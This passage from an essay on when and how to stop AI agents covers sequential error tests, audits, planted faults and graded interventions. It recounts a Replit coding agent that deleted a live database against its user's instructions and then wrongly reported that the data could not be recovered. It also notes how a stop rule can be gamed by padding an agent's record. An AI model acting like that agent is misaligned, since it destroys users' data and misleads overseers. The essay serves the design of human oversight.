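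The test can take longer to reach a verdict when a system's true error rate lies between the two chosen rates. *Trial Sequential Analysis* suggests that this may be why medical researchers rarely use the test, since a trial might never end. The problem is mild in this example. At about 2.5 errors per 1,000 actions, the effects of errors and clean actions on the total cancel out on average, but the total still reaches one of the limits after roughly 1,200 actions.

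Changes in the system are a greater worry. Somebody may update an agent or give it harder tasks just after it has passed, so the operator has to start a new test at once. An agent can also deteriorate suddenly during a test. After 500 clean actions its total is −2.0, so it takes four errors in quick succession to stop it. The operator can prevent this by never letting the total fall below zero. Past good behaviour then doesn't offset later errors, but the test produces more false stops.

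Restarting also raises the overall chance of a false stop. In this example, the actual risk is about 3% per test instead of 5%, because each error moves the total by a large step. Over 20 tests in a row, a tolerable system has about a 45% chance of at least one false stop. An intolerable system has a 10% chance of passing the first test and only a 1% chance of passing the first two.

### Acts that need their own rule

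Wald's test cannot be relied on to prevent a single disastrous error. In the example, an intolerable system takes about 720 actions on average before the test ends, and makes three or four errors in that time. That is acceptable if the errors are wrong file names, but not if one of them destroys a company's records.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database even though its user had repeatedly told it not to make changes. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case and treats permissions and separate environments as the first line of defence.

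A catastrophic or irreversible act therefore needs a rule that applies before the act, rather than after a set number of cases. The operator can block the agent from deleting live data, or hold the command until a person approves it. If such an act succeeds anyway, the operator should stop the agent after that one case, because the block has failed. The operator can justify this with the earlier formula. If a missed stop does 100,000 times as much harm as a false one, stopping is the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above about 1 in 100,000.

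These rules work only if the list of acts is short. A rule that requires approval for every command causes the same approval fatigue seen in users of coding agents, who stop reading what they approve. The list must also describe effects, not just commands, because an agent can empty a database without using a command called "delete".

### When one error leads to another

Wald's test assumes that errors are independent. An agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file and then misread the result of its own edit. One mistake then adds three errors to the total, and Wald's test may stop a system whose long-run error rate is tolerable. That stop may still be justified, because more errors may follow.

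Yan and colleagues looked for such clustering in two sets of records. In 163 sessions of coding agents, they marked errors (incorrect claims and invalid actions), fitted a model to some sessions, and tested its predictions on the other 78. The model predicted the timing of errors better when it included the history of earlier ones. The same was true of failures in 950 runs of a different set of tasks. The evidence is preliminary, because the test sessions contained only 52 errors and the labels were provisional.

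They then built a model of when a person should take back control. Control lies either with a person, who is expensive and decides how carefully to check the work, or with the AI, which is cheaper and less reliable. Every error adds one to each of several memory scores, which fade at different speeds. A learning algorithm uses these scores to set how urgently control should switch, balancing the quality of the work against supervision costs, instability and handovers. In a typical simulated run, taking over became more urgent after errors, and handing control back became more urgent the longer no errors occurred.

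In simulations, this policy did better than leaving either the person or the AI in charge throughout. But its choices depended heavily on the assumed costs. When the simulations started under AI control, raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level cut the share of time under human control from 76% to 14%. An operator who misjudges that cost will get a policy that gives the person control far too often or hardly at all.

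The results come entirely from a simulated project. Yan and colleagues assumed that checking makes further errors less likely and that the supervisor sees every error promptly. The policy sets only how likely a switch is at each moment, so it can't guarantee an instant stop. They say that critical incidents may need an immediate override outside the model.

### Finding the errors that nobody sees

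Undetected errors distort a counting rule more than clustered errors do. Suppose reviewers notice only half of an agent's errors. An agent that makes 5 errors per 1,000 actions then appears to make 2.5, and its chance of passing Wald's test rises from 10% to about 60%. The test is still calculated correctly, but from an incomplete count of errors.

Operators can measure how much they miss by planting faults. If a team slips 50 known errors into an agent's output and reviewers find 30, the reviewers catch about 60%. Finding 12 real errors would then suggest a total of about 20. The operator can adjust the test for the catch rate. At 50%, the operator would compare 0.5 visible errors per 1,000 with 2.5, which restores the intended risks but takes about twice as many actions.

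Airlines can safely plant faults in a simulator. Van Es describes a 1970 study in which Qantas pilots expected a normal takeoff, but an engine failed just before V1. In 86% of cases, somebody called out the problem within two seconds. The pilot then took more than two seconds to react in 35% of cases, and more than four seconds in 17%. A plane gains 3 to 6 knots every second at that stage, so a pilot who correctly decides to stop but reacts slowly can end up stopping after V1. Van Es recommends adding unannounced failures, including burst tyres, to routine simulator training and recording how long pilots take to decide.

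If planted faults are easier to find than real ones, the team will overestimate its catch rate. People also become suspicious when they know about the test, as one programmer did in the experiment with planted coding faults. In live work, a planted fault that everyone misses can cause real harm, so the team needs a reliable way to remove it.

Random audits avoid some of these problems because they examine real work. An expert takes randomly chosen actions, including ones that look normal, and checks them thoroughly against the original records. The number of actions to check rises quickly as faults become rarer. For a 95% chance of including at least one fault, the expert needs about 600 actions if the fault rate is 5 per 1,000, and about 3,000 if it is 1 per 1,000. The audit will still miss a fault in the sample if the expert doesn't recognise it.

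An agent can also stop and ask for help. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a review of 50 works, describes robots that do this using a statistical method called conformal prediction. The designers use past tasks to work out how many options the robot must keep open to include the right one, say, 90% of the time. If several options remain for a new task, the robot asks a person. The guarantee weakens when new tasks differ from the past ones.

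Asking a language model how sure it is works less well. According to Moghaddam and Alipour, models rarely express doubt unless prompted, and even then they tend to be overconfident. An agent that is confidently wrong won't ask for help, so this method can supplement audits but not replace them.

### Checking the people who stop the system

Audits of the agent measure how often it fails, but not whether people stop it at the right moments. To learn that, an operator has to replay stops, as Google did with its drivers' takeovers, and also examine moments when nobody stopped the agent.

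The second task is much harder. In the first worked example, 58 of about 3,620 stops were correct, so replaying 500 of them would turn up about eight correct ones. The 42 missed stops were among more than 96,000 continuations. A random sample of 1,000 continuations would contain a missed stop less than half the time.

A mixed sample is more practical. Reviewers can choose most continuations using an independent measure of danger, such as distance to a pedestrian or access to sensitive files, and then weight the results to correct for this selection. They should choose the rest at random to have some chance of finding dangers that the measure misses. Before they learn how each moment turned out, they should also record how alarming it looked. They can then compare equally dangerous moments that looked more or less alarming.

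Gaube and colleagues allow for this kind of work by separating layers of oversight. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects individual AI reports as they come in, safety officers look for patterns across many cases, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual requirements. When the researchers applied their framework to hiring and wrote down the roles, they found a risk that two people officially in charge of oversight would each leave it to the other, so a stop criterion needs to name the person who acts on it.

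### Slowing, restricting or pausing first

People will hesitate to use a criterion if the only response it allows is a complete shutdown. Stopping can itself do harm, for example when a pilot aborts a takeoff after V1, or when an agent is stopped partway through changing a company's records.

A small calculation shows what milder responses add. Suppose that unchecked danger would cost 1,000 units, and that the operator has these options (all the figures are invented):

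| Response | Cost of the response | Share of the harm prevented | Best when the chance of danger is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | None | Below 0.2% |
| Slow or restrict | 1 | 50% | 0.2% to 2.25% |
| Pause | 10 | 90% | 2.25% to 90% |
| Shut down | 100 | 100% | Above 90% |

If the operator could only continue or shut down, shutting down would be worthwhile only if the chance of danger were above 10%. The milder options let the operator act on evidence fifty times weaker.

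Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes a range of such responses, which he distinguishes from an emergency stop because the AI resumes afterwards. In his example of a self-parking car, the driver can pause the car while small children walk past, take the wheel to avoid a tree's roots, or tell the car to keep a greater distance from obstacles this time. For decisions about individual cases, a person can similarly reject a recommendation, change it, or alter the threshold behind it.

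Herrmann's interventions expire automatically, so nobody has to remember to switch back. The loosening of a limit should expire the same way, and Citigroup could have used this for the price limit it loosened during the pandemic. But automatic expiry is dangerous when the intervention keeps people safe, because if a pause ends on a timer while the fault remains, the system will resume in the same condition. A safety pause should end only when somebody has evidence that the hazard has gone.

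Slowing a system down helps only if it gives someone time to notice the harm. Similarly, limiting an agent to read-only access would not prevent it from leaking what it reads.

### Rules with a reviewed right to stop

Every fixed rule depends on a guess about which dangers will occur. On 8 March 2017, a charter plane carrying 116 people was taking off from Ypsilanti, Michigan. After V1, the captain tried to raise the nose, but the plane did not respond. High winds had jammed part of the tail while the plane was parked, and the crew's checks could not have detected it. The captain rejected the takeoff 12 seconds after V1, although the other pilot questioned the decision, according to AOPA, a pilots' association.

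A captain rejected a takeoff after V1, the speed beyond which pilots are normally committed to taking off, because his jetliner could not fly. The plane left the runway at about 115 mph, and nobody was seriously hurt. In NTSB's *Undetectable Flight Control Malfunction Cause of Jetliner Runway Excursion* (2019), investigators credited his quick decision with helping people survive. An absolute ban on stopping after V1 would have required him to keep accelerating.

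The captain's cue was also better than a loud bang, because unresponsive controls are direct evidence that a plane may not fly. Van Es recommends turning more of these judgments into "if–then" rules. An exception that reads "the controls do not respond" depends less on how alarmed the pilot is than one that reads "the plane seems unsafe".

People may also game a stop rule. In the earlier test, about 400 clean actions cancel one error, so a developer could improve an agent's record by having it perform trivial steps. Publishing a limit can also change behaviour, as in the magnet effect on stock markets. Counting only consequential actions and keeping secret which cases are audited both make padding harder.

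The chosen measure may also have little to do with harm, and setting the threshold with statistical care will not fix that. A test of error rate will fail an agent that makes many spelling mistakes but pass one that rarely errs and leaks passwords. California's new count of hard braking by self-driving cars misses a car that drives into a closed lane without braking hard.

Letting a person stop the system when no rule requires it can cover some of these gaps, but it also lets that person act on the vivid cues the rules were meant to exclude. Of the 135 stops after V1 in Van Es's sample, about 44 were right, 64 were wrong and 27 were unclear. The sample includes only stops that became accidents or serious incidents, but it suggests that pilots use this discretion wrongly more often than rightly. The discretion may still be worth having, because running off a runway is often survivable and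 crashing after takeoff usually isn't.

Medical researchers use a similar mix. An independent committee usually compares the interim results with the limits, and Ciolino and colleagues advise that these limits should generally not be binding. In one large trial, described in *The effect of tranexamic acid on the risk of death and hysterectomy*, the organizers told the committee to look for a difference of about three standard errors, but stated that no purely mathematical rule could define sufficient proof. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial plans, asks researchers to explain their stopping guidelines in advance and say who makes the final decision.

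This evidence shows what experienced people recommend, not what works best. Neither the aviation figures nor the medical guidance compares a rule alone, judgment alone and the two together. The forecasting experiments come closer, since tightly limited adjustments to a model were associated with better forecasts than unrestricted ones, but those experiments involved no risk of injury.

People overseeing an AI system should probably have less freedom than a trial committee to continue when the rule requires a stop. At Citigroup, the hard blocks worked but the soft warnings did not. So a person on duty should be free to stop the system even when the rule doesn't require it, but should need someone else's agreement to keep it running when the rule does. If stopping is itself dangerous, as it is for a plane after V1, the rule has to restrict stops as well.

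Each discretionary stop then needs a review that separates the decision from its outcome. *500 Meters to Spare* (Lacagnina, 2011) describes a first officer who rejected a takeoff after V1 because he believed the plane was unsafe. The Dutch Safety Board called such stops improper in principle, but neither faulted nor condoned his decision. Someone reviewing a stopped AI system could similarly ask what the person saw and what a replay shows. If the person recognised a danger that no rule covered, the operator can write a new rule. If a harmless cue caused the stop, the operator can change the display or the training.

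Reviews can discourage people from stopping if only stops bring questions and paperwork. An operator can reduce that pressure by also reviewing some of each person's decisions to carry on, and by never penalising a false stop that was reasonable on the evidence at the time.
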